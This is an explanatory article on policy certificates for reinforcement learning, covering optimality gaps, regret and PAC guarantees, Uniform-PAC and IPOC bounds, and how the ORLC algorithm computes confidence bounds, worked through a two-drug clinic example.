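# Bounding how far a reinforcement learning policy is from optimal while it is still learning

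## What is being bounded, and why can the agent not simply observe it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision it receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its policy, or way of deciding, to collect more reward later. While it learns, its performance can fall as well as rise, and someone watching usually has no direct way to tell how good its current policy is. A policy certificate partly addresses this problem. Before acting, the agent outputs a bound on how far its coming performance can lie below the best achievable, and the bound holds with a probability that the user has chosen. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposed such bounds with healthcare, finance and automated customer service in mind, where a person might want to step in before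 a bad decision.

### Patients as episodes

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Suppose a clinic lets an agent choose between two blood-pressure drugs for patients who each come for four visits. At every visit, the agent observes a state, which here is whether the patient's pressure is in range. It then picks an action, drug A or drug B, and receives a reward between 0 and 1, which here is 1 if the pressure is in range at that visit and 0 if it is not. The probabilities of the patient's state at the next visit depend only on the current state and the chosen drug. This condition is called the Markov property.

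Each patient's course of treatment is a separate episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, H, so here H = 4. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the general definition: a set of S states, a set of A actions, transition probabilities and rewards for each step, a horizon, and a probability distribution over starting states.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. The action may also depend on the step, because the best choice with one visit left can differ from the best choice with three left. A policy's return is the expected sum of rewards it collects in an episode, meaning the average over the randomness in how patients respond. The value function gives the expected sum of rewards from any given state and step onward, so the return is the value at the start.

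Suppose every patient arrives with pressure out of range. Drug A brings it into range by the next visit with probability 0.5, drug B with probability 0.8, and once in range it stays there on either drug. Working backwards from the fourth visit gives the value function of the policy "always A". At the fourth visit, the out-of-range state has value 0 and the in-range state has value 1. At the third, the out-of-range state has value 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. At the second, it has value 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, since half the patients gain two visits in range and the other half are still out of range. At the first, it has value 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 2.125, which is the return of "always A". The same calculation for "always B" gives 2.752. No policy does better in this clinic, so "always B" is an optimal policy and 2.752 is the optimal return.

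The optimality gap is the difference between the two. Write πₖ for the policy that the agent uses in episode k, ρ(πₖ) for its return and ρ⋆ for the optimal return. Then

Δₖ = ρ⋆ − ρ(πₖ).

For an agent that prescribes A throughout, the gap is 2.752 − 2.125 = 0.627, so it loses a bit over half a visit in range per patient. Since every reward lies between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed H. Some problems also have a context, which is information that the agent sees before the episode and that affects rewards and transitions, such as the patient's medical record. The optimal return then varies from patient to patient, and the gap is defined for the current patient.

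### Why the gap stays hidden

The calculations above used the probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, which the agent does not know. It observes only one total per patient. On "always A" the total is 3 for half of all patients, 2 for a quarter, 1 for an eighth and 0 for an eighth. On "always B" it is 3 for 80% of patients and 0 for 0.8%. So 3 is the most common total on either drug, and a total of 0 can happen even under the best policy. Each total is a single random draw from a distribution whose mean is the return.

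In simulators, researchers estimate a policy's return by holding the policy fixed, running it many times and averaging the results. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) did this for each policy that its agents passed through, running it from 500 starting states. To do the same, a clinic would have to keep a half-learned policy in use for hundreds of patients, but a learning agent may well change its policy after every patient.

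Averaging would also estimate only the current policy's return, and the gap depends on ρ⋆ as well. An agent that has only ever prescribed drug A can estimate its return of 2.125 as precisely as it likes, but its data would look the same whether drug B never worked (a gap of 0) or always worked by the next visit (a gap of 0.875). The optimal return depends on actions the agent has not taken, so to learn about it the agent has to explore, which means trying policies that may turn out to be bad.

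This is one reason performance does not climb steadily. If drug B had worked with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8, the first patient to receive it throughout would have had an expected 1.048 visits in range, compared with 2.125 on the drug the agent had already learned about. Trying B would still have been reasonable for a learner. Dann and colleagues note that sharp drops are common when an agent starts to explore a new part of the state space.

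Echevarrieta and colleagues measured how large such setbacks are for Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm for training neural-network policies, on seven simulated control tasks with 30 runs each. Their score is 0 if the current policy is the best so far and 1 if its return has dropped to the running average or below. The median ranged from 0.02 on a spacecraft-landing task to 0.44 on a two-legged walking task, where the current policy had typically lost a little under half of the best policy's lead over the average.

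These figures are good evidence that setbacks happen, but weaker evidence that exploration causes them. The same researchers list other causes, including that the agent learns from data generated by its own changing policy and that it builds new estimates from old ones. The cause makes little difference to a patient who arrives during a setback.

### The policy the agent plays and the policy it would recommend

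During learning, "the agent's policy" can mean either the played policy, which the agent runs next in order to learn, or the recommended policy, which it would return if learning stopped now. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) made this distinction for bandit problems, which amount to MDPs with a single state and a single step. In each round, the learner chooses one option to try and one to recommend.

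Whether mistakes during learning matter, or only the final choice, depends on whether a bad trial harms anyone. Bubeck and colleagues contrast trials of treatments for a severe disease, where patients are treated as part of the test and every wrong treatment harms somebody, with tests of cosmetic creams, where the company tries several formulas first and only the quality of the one it sells counts. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) extends this distinction to full MDPs. It describes an identification algorithm as a rule for gathering data, a rule for stopping, and a recommendation, which is a guess at a near-optimal policy.

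In the blood-pressure clinic, the agent might play "always B" on the next patient while it would still recommend "always A". Bounding the gap of one policy does not bound the gap of the other. Dann and colleagues' certificates apply to the played policy, since the next patient will be treated under it.

### The two certificates

Before episode k, and after seeing the context if there is one, the agent outputs its policy πₖ and two certificates for it. The return certificate is an interval that contains the policy's return ρ(πₖ). The optimality certificate is an upper bound εₖ on the gap Δₖ. Both certificates apply to the coming episode, whereas the older regret and PAC guarantees cover many episodes taken together. From here on, "certificate" alone means the optimality certificate.

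The return certificate and the optimality certificate serve different needs. Dann and colleagues suggest that a doctor would want to intervene unless the policy reaches some minimum treatment outcome, which calls for the return certificate. A small optimality gap would not be enough, because if every available drug works poorly, even a near-optimal policy gives the patient a poor outcome. Someone who lets an agent learn a trading strategy may care more about how much less money it makes while learning than the best strategy would, which the optimality certificate bounds.

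In their plain-language account for the Stanford AI Lab, the same researchers fold the two into one interval [l, u], where l is a lower bound on the return of the current policy and u is an upper bound on the optimal return. No policy can beat the optimal one, so

l ≤ ρ(πₖ) ≤ ρ⋆ ≤ u.

The interval therefore contains the policy's return, and the gap is at most the interval's length, u − l. If the agent announces l = 1.9 and u = 2.9 before the next patient, its policy's expected number of visits in range is at least 1.9 and at most 1 below the best possible.

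With those numbers, the certificate is 1 whether the agent is playing "always A", whose true gap is 0.627, or "always B", whose true gap is 0. A small certificate is evidence of a good policy, but a large one may reflect either a bad policy or a shortage of data, and nobody can tell which from the certificate alone. The agent could even announce the interval from 0 to H before every episode. That interval would always contain the true gap, but it would be vacuous, meaning that its upper end is no smaller than the largest possible gap. Dann and colleagues therefore also require certificates to shrink as data accumulate.

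### What the failure probability covers

Certificates can be wrong because they are computed from data that may be unrepresentative. The user therefore sets a failure probability δ, such as 0.05. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, *for all episodes k*, the return certificate contains ρ(πₖ) and εₖ ≥ Δₖ.

The strength of the guarantee depends on whether "for all episodes" is inside or outside the probability statement. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) explain this for ordinary confidence intervals in *Confidence Horizons*. A 95% guarantee can apply to the interval at each sample size separately, or to the intervals at every sample size at once. If 1,000 patients each have a certificate with a separate 5% risk of being false, up to 50 certificates would be false on average. Under the joint guarantee, the chance that any of them is false is at most 5%.

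A supervisor needs the joint version because she will check the certificates as they arrive and act on what she sees. Intervals that are valid only at a sample size fixed beforehand lose their guarantee when used this way. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in web companies' online experiments, where analysts check results continuously with methods made for a single look and so raise false alarms far more often than they intend. Intervals that are valid at all times are wider, though in the paper's comparison a well-chosen construction stays within twice the usual width over a very large range of sample sizes.

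The joint guarantee also lets the agent choose among its past policies by their certificates. If all patients are alike, it can recommend the policy with the smallest certificate, and the bound for that policy still holds. This is less simple with contexts, because a policy certified as good for one patient may be poor for another.

The 95% guarantee means that if the clinic reran the whole programme many times from the first patient, with fresh luck each time, every certificate would be true in at least 95% of the reruns. The guarantee doesn't cover the other reruns, which might have one false certificate or hundreds. False certificates are quite likely to cluster, because successive certificates rest on nearly the same data.

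A certificate concerns the expected sum of rewards, so it does not forecast an individual patient's outcome. Dann and colleagues stress that one cannot in general predict the sum itself accurately. An agent that plays "always A" could correctly certify an expected return of at least 2 even though a quarter of its patients would have fewer than two visits in range. Under "always B", a certificate of exactly 0 would be correct even though eight patients in a thousand would never reach the target. For high-stakes uses, Dann and colleagues suggest certificates for other quantities, such as the average over the worst outcomes, but leave them to future work.

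### What any such bound needs

Bounding the gap requires an upper bound on the optimal return, a lower bound on the current policy's return, and assumptions under which data from past episodes are informative about the next one.

The upper bound has to cover policies that the agent has never run. Checking them one by one is feasible only in toy problems. The clinic, with two states, two drugs and four visits, already has 2⁸ = 256 deterministic policies, and an MDP with 10 states, 40 actions and five steps has about 10⁸⁰. The bound must also account for how well untried actions might perform. Until the agent has data on drug B, it has to allow for the possibility that B always works, so its certificate cannot become small.

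The lower bound is difficult because the agent must judge its policy using the same data it used to build it. The agent chose what looked best in that data, and some of what looked best was luck. Many methods can estimate the return of a policy fixed in advance, but according to Dann and colleagues they give little or no guarantee when the policy was built from the data used for the estimate.

The bound also depends on assumptions about the clinic. The recorded state must contain everything that matters for what happens next, and later patients must respond to the drugs with the same probabilities as earlier ones, or differ only through a recorded context whose influence the model describes correctly. Either assumption can fail. Patients who had side effects may stop taking their pills, which the state does not record, or a neighbouring hospital may close and send over older and sicker people.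 Steier urges users to verify the assumptions before they apply any guarantee of this kind, and warns that a bound derived for one class of models can produce misleading confidence when applied to another. The failure probability δ accounts only for unlucky data within the assumed model. If the model is wrong, a certificate of 0.1 at δ = 0.05 can be false for every patient.

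## Why do regret and PAC guarantees say little about the current policy?

Even when the assumed model is right, a proven guarantee about a learning agent may be of little use to the next patient. Researchers usually prove a regret bound or a PAC bound, and an agent can satisfy either one while giving that patient the worse drug without anyone noticing.

### Regret bounds a total

The regret after T episodes is the sum of the optimality gaps so far:

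R(T) = Σ Δₖ, summed over k = 1, …, T.

A regret bound is a function F(T), derived before learning begins, that R(T) exceeds with probability at most δ. Some bounds cover only the expected value of R(T). In most problems of interest, the best achievable F grows like √T, so the average gap shrinks like 1/√T and the agent improves on average.

Suppose the regret bound is 100 for 10,000 episodes, so the average gap is at most 0.01. An agent can meet this bound with a gap of 0.01 in every episode, or with a gap of 1 in 100 episodes and no gap in the rest. Those 100 episodes can come at any time, including the end. In the blood-pressure clinic, where "always A" has a gap of 0.627, the bound allows 159 patients to receive drug A throughout, and they could be the 159 most recent ones. An episode picked at random from the 10,000 has at most a 1% chance of having a gap of 1 or more, but the bound allows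 any particular patient's gap to be as large as H.

Even after many episodes, a regret bound doesn't guarantee that the current policy is good. An agent could have a gap of 1 in every episode whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and no gap in the others. Its regret after T episodes would be the number of squares up to T, which is at most √T. It would meet a √T bound at every T, yet its gap would be 1 in episode 10,000 and in infinitely many later episodes. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, prove more generally that an algorithm with optimal regret may still make infinitely many mistakes of any size. They also point out that regret, being a sum, can't separate a few severe complications from many minor side effects, a distinction doctors care about. Steier calls regret an average-case metric, suited to long-running systems where people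 can tolerate occasional mistakes.

### PAC bounds count the bad episodes

In a PAC guarantee, the user picks a tolerance ε, and an episode counts as a mistake if its gap exceeds ε. N(ε) is the number of mistakes over the whole run, however long it lasts. A mistake-style PAC bound is a number F(ε, δ) that N(ε) exceeds with probability at most δ.

This bound excludes the agent that fails at every square number, since that agent makes infinitely many mistakes at any tolerance below 1. But it limits only how many mistakes an agent makes, not when it makes them. If F is 100, the agent may make 99 mistakes in its first month and the last one ten years later. The bound also doesn't count gaps below ε as mistakes, so an agent whose gap stays just above ε/2 forever makes none. According to Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, many PAC algorithms behave like this because they stop learning once they have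 found a policy within ε of optimal.

Another version of PAC, borrowed from supervised learning, guarantees a good policy at the end. The agent runs for N episodes and then outputs a policy whose gap is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. N depends on ε, δ and the size of the problem, so it is the same for a clinic where drug B is obviously better as for one where the drugs hardly differ. This guarantee may be enough for a company testing cosmetic creams, but a clinic has to treat N patients before it applies, and if the clinic has to stop halfway, it has no guarantee.

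An algorithm cannot satisfy both a finite PAC bound and a sublinear bound on *expected* regret. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill show this with a bandit problem equivalent to choosing one of two drugs for each patient. Suppose drug A works with probability ½ + d and drug B with probability ½. At a tolerance below d, every use of B is a mistake, so an agent with a finite PAC bound will, with high probability, try B only finitely often. If B instead works with probability ½ + 2d, a finite run of trials can still give equally poor results by chance, so there is some chance that the agent stops using B here too. Every later patient then has a chance of success that is d lower than it could be, and the agent's expected regret grows in proportion to T.

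### Uniform-PAC covers every tolerance at once

The conflict disappears if the regret bound only has to hold with probability 1 − δ, because the allowed failure probability δ then covers the unlucky runs. *Unifying PAC and Regret* uses this to define a stronger guarantee called Uniform-PAC, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, N(ε) ≤ F(ε, δ) *for all ε > 0 at once*.

If F = 100/ε², at most 100 episodes have a gap above 1, at most 10,000 have a gap above 0.1, and at most a million have a gap above 0.01. Because the gap exceeds any given tolerance in only finitely many episodes, it converges to zero.

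A regret bound follows by sorting. Write C for the 100 in this example and arrange the gaps of the first T episodes from largest to smallest. If the j-th largest gap is g, then at least j episodes have gaps above any ε smaller than g, so j ≤ C/ε² for each such ε, and therefore g ≤ √(C/j). Adding these up for j = 1, …, T gives

R(T) ≤ √C · (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T) ≤ 2√(CT).

With C = 100 and T = 10,000, the regret is at most 2,000. Steier gives the general form of this bound as the integral, over ε from 0 to H, of the smaller of F(ε, δ) and the number of episodes so far.

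An ordinary PAC bound is much weaker in this respect. It concerns a single ε, so it guarantees only that each mistake adds at most H to the regret and every other episode at most ε, which gives R(T) ≤ H · C/ε² + εT. The last term grows linearly with T. Even if the user chooses ε to suit a particular T, the bound is of order T^(2/3), and Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill show that no better conversion exists.

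Older algorithms fail to be Uniform-PAC, and keep making mistakes late in learning, because of how they account for uncertainty. Many add a margin for uncertainty, called the confidence width, to the estimated value of each action and take the action with the highest total. In algorithms designed for low regret, this width is typically proportional to √(log T / n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. While an action goes untried, n stays the same and log T keeps growing, so the agent will always eventually try it again. The 2017 algorithm, UBEV, uses a width of roughly √(log log n / n), which does not change until the agent tries the action again. In simulations on random MDPs with 5, 50 and 200 states, UBEV also learned much faster than an algorithm that differed in little besides the width.

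"Unifying PAC and Regret" calls Uniform-PAC the new "gold-standard" of theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning, but Uniform-PAC limits only how many episodes can have a gap above each ε, not when they occur. If the limit is F = 100/ε², up to 25 episodes may have a gap above 2, and one of them may be the millionth. The gap converges to zero with probability at least 1 − δ, but an observer can't tell from the guarantee how large it is now.

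### A learner that may answer "I don't know"

An older framework does cover the learner's current predictions. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) designed the KWIK framework, named after their paper *Knows What It Knows*, for problems where the learner's actions affect which data it gets, as in reinforcement learning. A KWIK learner must answer each of a series of questions with either a prediction or "I don't know". With high probability, all its predictions must be accurate to within a chosen tolerance, and it may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

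Suppose a learner must estimate how often drug B brings a patient's pressure into range, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, requires 185 observations. The learner outputs "I don't know" until it has them, and from then on it can report the frequency in those 185.

So a doctor would know at every moment whether to rely on the learner's output, which no regret or PAC bound provides. But KWIK gives only a yes or no at one tolerance. The result is the same for a learner with 184 observations as for one with none, and a learner that has passed the test need not become more accurate. Dann and colleagues describe policy certificates as, in a sense, a generalization of KWIK, with a number in place of the yes or no.

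### The IPOC definition

Their formal requirement is the IPOC bound, short for "individual policy certificates". Write Iₖ for the return certificate that the agent outputs before episode k. The optimality certificate εₖ must be at least as large as the width of this interval. The agent has an IPOC bound F if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it satisfies condition 1 together with either 2a or 2b:

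- **1. Validity.** For every episode k, the interval Iₖ contains the policy's return and εₖ ≥ Δₖ.
- **2a. Cumulative version.** For every T, the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + … up to episode T is at most F(W, T, δ).
- **2b. Mistake version.** For every ε > 0, the number of episodes with εₖ > ε is at most F(W, ε, δ).

Here W stands for properties of the environment, such as S, A and H, some of which may be unknown. The requirement on the width of Iₖ adds no difficulty, because the interval [l, u] introduced earlier can serve as Iₖ, with εₖ = u − l.

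Validity alone is trivial to achieve, because an algorithm can issue a vacuous certificate of H before every episode. Over T episodes, these certificates add up to HT, which exceeds any F that grows more slowly than T once T is large. Each certificate also exceeds any ε below H, so they fail the mistake version as well.

To meet the size condition, an agent has to improve its policy as well as report its gap honestly. An agent that ignores its data and prescribes drug A to everybody has a gap of 0.627 each time. Its certificates, if valid, therefore sum to at least 0.627T, so no bound of order √T can hold.

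The other prescribes drug B to everybody, which is optimal in this clinic, so its regret is zero and it satisfies every regret and PAC bound. But it never tries drug A, so it would see the same data in a clinic where A always worked by the next visit. The optimal return there would be 3 instead of 2.752, and the gap of "always B" would be 0.248. To be valid in both clinics, its certificates must stay at 0.248 or above for every patient (apart from the failure probability δ), so their sum again grows in proportion to T. To meet an IPOC bound, the agent must collect enough evidence about drug A to establish that its policy is good.

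### What follows from an IPOC bound

A valid certificate is never smaller than the gap, so any limit on the certificates is a limit on the gaps too. For the cumulative version this gives a regret bound in one line:

Σ Δₖ ≤ Σ εₖ ≤ F(W, T, δ).

If the bound of 100 over 10,000 episodes in the earlier example instead applies to the sum of the certificates, at most 100 episodes can have a certificate of 1 or more. These include every episode with a gap of 1 or more. The clinic sees which episodes they are before it treats the patients, though some may be false alarms, with gaps below 1.

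The smallest of a set of numbers is at most their average, so at least one of the 10,000 certificates is 0.01 or less. A regret bound of 100 also implies that some policy among the 10,000 had a gap of at most 0.01, but it doesn't identify which one. With certificates, the agent can identify such a policy and, if all patients are alike, keep using it. More generally, if F is c√T for some constant c, the smallest certificate after T episodes is at most c/√T, so one of size ε or less appears within about c²/ε² episodes. Without contexts, this gives the guarantee of a good policy at the end for all ε at once, so the user need not choose a tolerance in advance and can interrupt the agent at any time.

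The mistake version is stronger. At most F(W, ε, δ) certificates exceed ε, so at least one of the first F(W, ε, δ) + 1 does not (rounding F down to a whole number if necessary). Any episode with Δₖ > ε also has εₖ > ε, so the same bound holds for the number of gaps above ε, which is exactly Uniform-PAC. The sorting argument works for certificates as well as for gaps, so a mistake bound of the form C/ε² limits the sum of the certificates to 2√(CT).

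A cumulative bound does not imply a mistake bound. For example, certificates that equal 1 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 in all others, sum to at most √T over the first T episodes but exceed ½ infinitely often. Dann and colleagues allow the weaker cumulative bound because one of their two algorithms, for problems where rewards and transitions depend linearly on the context, satisfies only that bound. Their other algorithm, ORLC, is for tabular problems and satisfies the mistake bound.

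Both versions allow the agent to play a bad policy late in learning, as long as the certificate is large at the time. They also set no per-episode limit on how far a certificate may overstate the gap, since F restricts only the total or the count.

### Guarantees for the last policy

Ruling out large gaps late in learning requires bounding each round's gap in advance. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guarantee that bounds the gap in every round by a function that decreases with the number of rounds. It shows that in bandit problems, algorithms that eliminate options can achieve a near-optimal guarantee of this type. It also shows that this is impossible for optimistic algorithms, which choose the option or policy with the highest upper bound. ORLC is optimistic, so its users probably have to accept some large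 gaps late in learning and rely on the certificates to flag them.

If all the constants in such a function were known, an agent could report the function's value as a valid certificate. But the value would depend only on the number of rounds and the size of the problem. Suppose two clinics have each treated their first 200 patients, and the results make the better drug obvious at one clinic but not at the other. Both clinics would get the same value, whereas a certificate computed from their data could differ between them.

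The same contrast appears in a recent guarantee for problems with safety constraints. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must maximise their return while keeping the expected totals of other quantities above set thresholds. The clinic might require at least 3.5 expected visits without side effects. A common method gives each constraint a penalty weight, which rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while the policy has room to spare. The policy and the weight can oscillate, leaving the policy alternately too lax and too strict. Its average over time may look fine even though the final policy is not. Even in its strict form, where a cautious episode cannot make up for an unsafe one, low regret guarantees only that a random mixture of all past policies performs well,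 not that the last policy does.

Tran and colleagues dampen these swings by adding terms that favour some randomness in the policy and keep the penalty weights on the constraints small. The user chooses a target ε and sets the algorithm's parameters to match. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's return is then within roughly ε of the best that the constraints allow, and the policy misses no threshold by more than roughly ε. An extra error term appears if the agent's class of policies is too simple, but it vanishes in tabular problems. In the tabular case, the number of episodes needed by the version that reuses old data grows like 1/ε⁶, so halving ε takes 64 times as many. The known lower bound grows only like 1/ε².

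Could the agent turn this guarantee into a number while it learns? Mostly it could not. The proof follows a quantity Φ that measures how far the current policy and prices are from the optimal policy and prices of the damped problem. Each update shrinks Φ by a fixed fraction, apart from errors of estimation and approximation, and the shortfall in return is at most

H^(3/2) · √(2Φ) + τH log A,

where τ is the strength of the damping. The agent can evaluate the second term but not Φ, because it doesn't know the optimum from which Φ measures the distance. The bound on the estimation error is no easier to evaluate, since it averages the confidence widths over the states that the policy would visit under the true dynamics. The paper controls both through rates with unspecified constants. To set the parameters, the user also has to know a margin by which at least one policy satisfies every constraint.

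The agent computes estimates of its current policy's return and constraint totals, with confidence widths that also contain unspecified constants. The estimates are deliberately optimistic, so they are upper bounds on what the current policy achieves. An optimality certificate needs an upper bound on the *best* return and a lower bound on the current policy's return, and the algorithm outputs neither. For the constraints, optimism is dangerous because it can hide a violation. The clinic's estimate of visits without side effects could be above 3.5 when the true figure is below it. The paper uses the word "certificate", but only for inequalities that the proof relies on.

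Tran and colleagues also ran their method on a small simulated problem for 15,000 policy updates, and the damped version swung much less than the undamped one. To plot the gaps in return and constraints, they evaluated each policy with the simulation's true model, which they had hidden from the learner and which a clinic would not have.

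## How does an agent compute a certificate from its own data?

To announce a certificate, an agent has to compute an upper bound on the optimal return and a lower bound on the return of the policy it is about to play, using only the data it already has. Dann and colleagues' tabular algorithm ORLC ("optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates") computes both bounds before every episode. Most of its components already appear in a problem with one state and one step.

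### Two arms

Take a bandit problem with two options, or arms (the name comes from slot machines). Each pull of an arm pays a reward between 0 and 1, and the arm's return is its mean reward. The user has set δ = 0.05. After n pulls of an arm, the agent averages the rewards and adds and subtracts the confidence width

w(n) = √( ln(4n(n+1)/δ) / (2n) ).

Suppose arm A has averaged a reward of 0.70 over 400 pulls, and arm B has averaged 0.60 over 100 pulls. The intervals extend 0.143 and 0.261 on either side of these averages, so they are about [0.557, 0.843] for A and [0.339, 0.861] for B.

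An optimistic learner plays the arm whose interval has the highest upper bound, which is B. If both intervals are correct, neither arm's value is above 0.861, and B's value is at least 0.339. The learner can therefore certify that B is within 0.861 − 0.339 = 0.522 of optimal.

If the agent had to recommend an arm now, A would be the better choice. The upper bound on the optimal return is still 0.861, and A's return is at least 0.557, so the certificate for A is 0.304. The certificate is always smallest for the arm with the highest *lower* bound, which may not be the arm an optimistic learner plays, because it chooses the one with the highest *upper* bound.

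When the agent is optimistic, the certificate is the width of the played policy's interval, because the top of that interval is also the upper bound on the optimal return. The calculation does not use the estimated difference of 0.10 between the arms.

This can make the certificate jump. If B's average stays at 0.60, the upper end of its interval falls just below A's after 18 more pulls, and the learner switches to A. The certificate then drops from 0.488 to 0.286 in one step because A's interval is narrower, even though a single pull adds almost no information.

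### Why the agent may look after every pull

The factor n(n+1) in the width is what makes the bound time-uniform. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n rewards misses the true mean by more than w with probability at most 2e^(−2nw²). For w = w(n), this equals

δ / (2n(n+1)).

The series 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … adds up to 1 because 1/(n(n+1)) = 1/n − 1/(n+1). Each arm therefore has a total risk of at most δ/2 over all sample sizes, and the two arms together have a risk of at most δ. With the user's δ of 5%, B's interval has a risk of at most 1.25% after B's first pull and about 0.00025% after its hundredth. The agent can check every interval because the formula already allots some risk to each one.

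An ordinary 95% interval limits the chance of error to 5% at only one sample size. If someone computes an interval at 100 pulls and again at 10,000, the old data make up only 1% of the new sample, so the second interval has a nearly independent 5% chance of missing the true value. The same happens at a million pulls, and so on, so anyone who keeps computing intervals will eventually get one that is wrong.

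*Concentration for sum of a random length sequence*, a solution to an exercise in Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook *Bandit Algorithms*, gives an extreme example of this problem. The observations are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the ordinary bound on the error of their average is √(2 ln(1/δ)/T), where T is the sample size. The bound fails with probability at most δ if T doesn't depend on the observations, but with probability 1 if sampling stops as soon as the bound is false. Replacing 1/δ with T(T+1)/δ restores the guarantee, the same correction as in w(n).

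A learning agent runs into this problem even if no supervisor is watching. It uses the rewards so far to decide how often to pull each arm. If it drops an arm after a run of bad luck, it stops collecting data on that arm while the average is too low. This is why Wijewardena (2024), in *Sub-Gaussian Random Variables, Tail Probability Bounds With Random Number of Samples*, treats averages over a random number of samples as a topic needed for bandit problems.

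A confidence sequence remains valid under any such rule. Howard and colleagues prove that containing the true value at all sample sizes at once is equivalent to containing it at a sample size chosen by any rule, even one that uses hindsight. They trace the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

This safety makes the agent's intervals wider. If the user had fixed a sample of 100 pulls per arm in advance, the width for B would have been 0.148 instead of 0.261. Part of the difference is avoidable, because w(n) spreads the risk in a simple way that puts ln n in the width. Howard and colleagues' sharper construction replaces it with ln ln n, which grows much more slowly. Adapted to rewards between 0 and 1, their formula gives widths of 0.106 for A and 0.208 for B. The agent would still play B, but its certificate would be 0.417 instead of 0.522.

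Both constructions hold exactly at every sample size. Mathis and Waudby-Smith distinguish them from *asymptotic* confidence sequences, which rely on the central limit theorem and are only approximately valid in large samples. An agent that has to output a certificate before its second episode has too little data to rely on asymptotic sequences.

### From counts to widths

In an MDP, the value of an action also depends on where it leads. ORLC therefore treats each state-action pair somewhat like an arm and then chains the pairs together. It assumes that the start state is known and that the probabilities are the same at every step of the episode, as they are in the blood-pressure clinic.

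Before each episode, the agent updates its estimates from all past episodes. For every state s and action a, it counts how many times the pair has occurred at any step, n(s,a). It averages the rewards it received on those occasions to get r̂(s,a), and it calculates the fraction of them on which each state s′ came next, P̂(s′|s,a). If out-of-range patients have received drug B 50 times and were in range at the next visit on 30 of those occasions, the estimated probability of moving into range is 0.6.

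ORLC's counterpart to w(n) is

φ(n) = √( (0.52/n) · (1.4 ln ln n + ln(26SA(H+1+S)/δ)) ),

which it caps at 1. This is a time-uniform bound of Howard and colleagues' type. The expression inside the last logarithm is there because δ now has to cover many more statements than in the bandit, about the reward and the next state of every pair. For the clinic, with two states, two drugs and four visits, the proof divides δ into 128 equal shares.

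No one knows in advance which episode will contain a pair's tenth occurrence, or whether there will be one. The proof therefore numbers a pair's observations by occurrence instead of by episode, and applies the time-uniform bound to that sequence. The bound holds after every occurrence, so it also holds at the start of each episode, whatever the count is.

The full confidence width ψ needs some notation. Write Uₕ(s) and Lₕ(s) for the upper and lower bounds that ORLC computes for state s at step h, and Ê for the average over next states with the estimated probabilities P̂. Then

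ψ = (1 + √12 · σ) · φ(n) + 45SH² · φ(n)² + (1/H) · Ê[Uₕ₊₁ − Lₕ₊₁].

In the bracket, the 1 covers the error in the estimated reward. The part with σ covers the error in the next state's estimated value caused by wrong transition probabilities, where σ is the standard deviation of the upper bound Uₕ₊₁ over the possible next states. If Uₕ₊₁ is the same for all of them, σ is 0, and it hardly matters which one the patient reaches. A width based only on the range of possible values would still be of order H · φ(n).

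The other two terms correct for two problems. The agent doesn't know the optimal values, and it has chosen its policy from the same data. Each problem adds to both terms. The correction with φ(n)² shrinks like 1/n, much faster than φ(n), but its constant is large enough to make early certificates vacuous.

### Backwards through the episode

ORLC now works from the last step of the episode to the first, as in the calculation of the value function for "always A", except that it carries two numbers instead of one. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so both bounds are 0. At each earlier step, it computes for every state and action

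Uₕ(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + Ê[Uₕ₊₁] + ψ,

Lₕ(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + Ê[Lₕ₊₁] − ψ,

and cuts off anything below 0 or above the number of steps that remain. Uₕ(s,a) is an upper bound on Q⋆(s,a), the expected sum of rewards from taking action a in state s at that step and acting optimally afterwards. Lₕ(s,a) is a lower bound on the same sum if the agent follows its *current* policy afterwards.

In each state, the policy takes the action with the highest Uₕ(s,a). The bounds for that action become Uₕ(s) and Lₕ(s), and the recursion moves one step back.

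The last two visits to the clinic show how this works. For simplicity, let ψ be 0.1 for both drugs when the patient is in range, and when the patient is out of range let it be 0.1 for drug A and 0.3 for the less familiar drug B. At the fourth visit, an in-range patient earns a reward of 1, so the interval is [0.9, 1]. An out-of-range patient earns 0, and the agent prescribes B because its upper bound of 0.3 is higher. The interval is [0, 0.3]. (The drug no longer matters at the last visit, but the agent does not know this.)

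Now take an out-of-range patient at the third visit, with estimated probabilities of getting into range of 0.5 on A and 0.6 on B.

| Drug at the third visit | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.75 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.35 |
| B | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.02 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.3 = 0.24 |

The agent chooses B, whose interval is [0.24, 1.02]. The true values from this point are 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, and each lies within its interval. As in the bandit, the agent has picked the action with the higher upper bound, even though A has the better guarantee.

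When the recursion reaches the first visit, ORLC has the interval [L₁, U₁] for the start state. It outputs the policy, this interval as the return certificate, and the interval's length U₁ − L₁ as the optimality certificate. Then it plays the episode and updates its counts.

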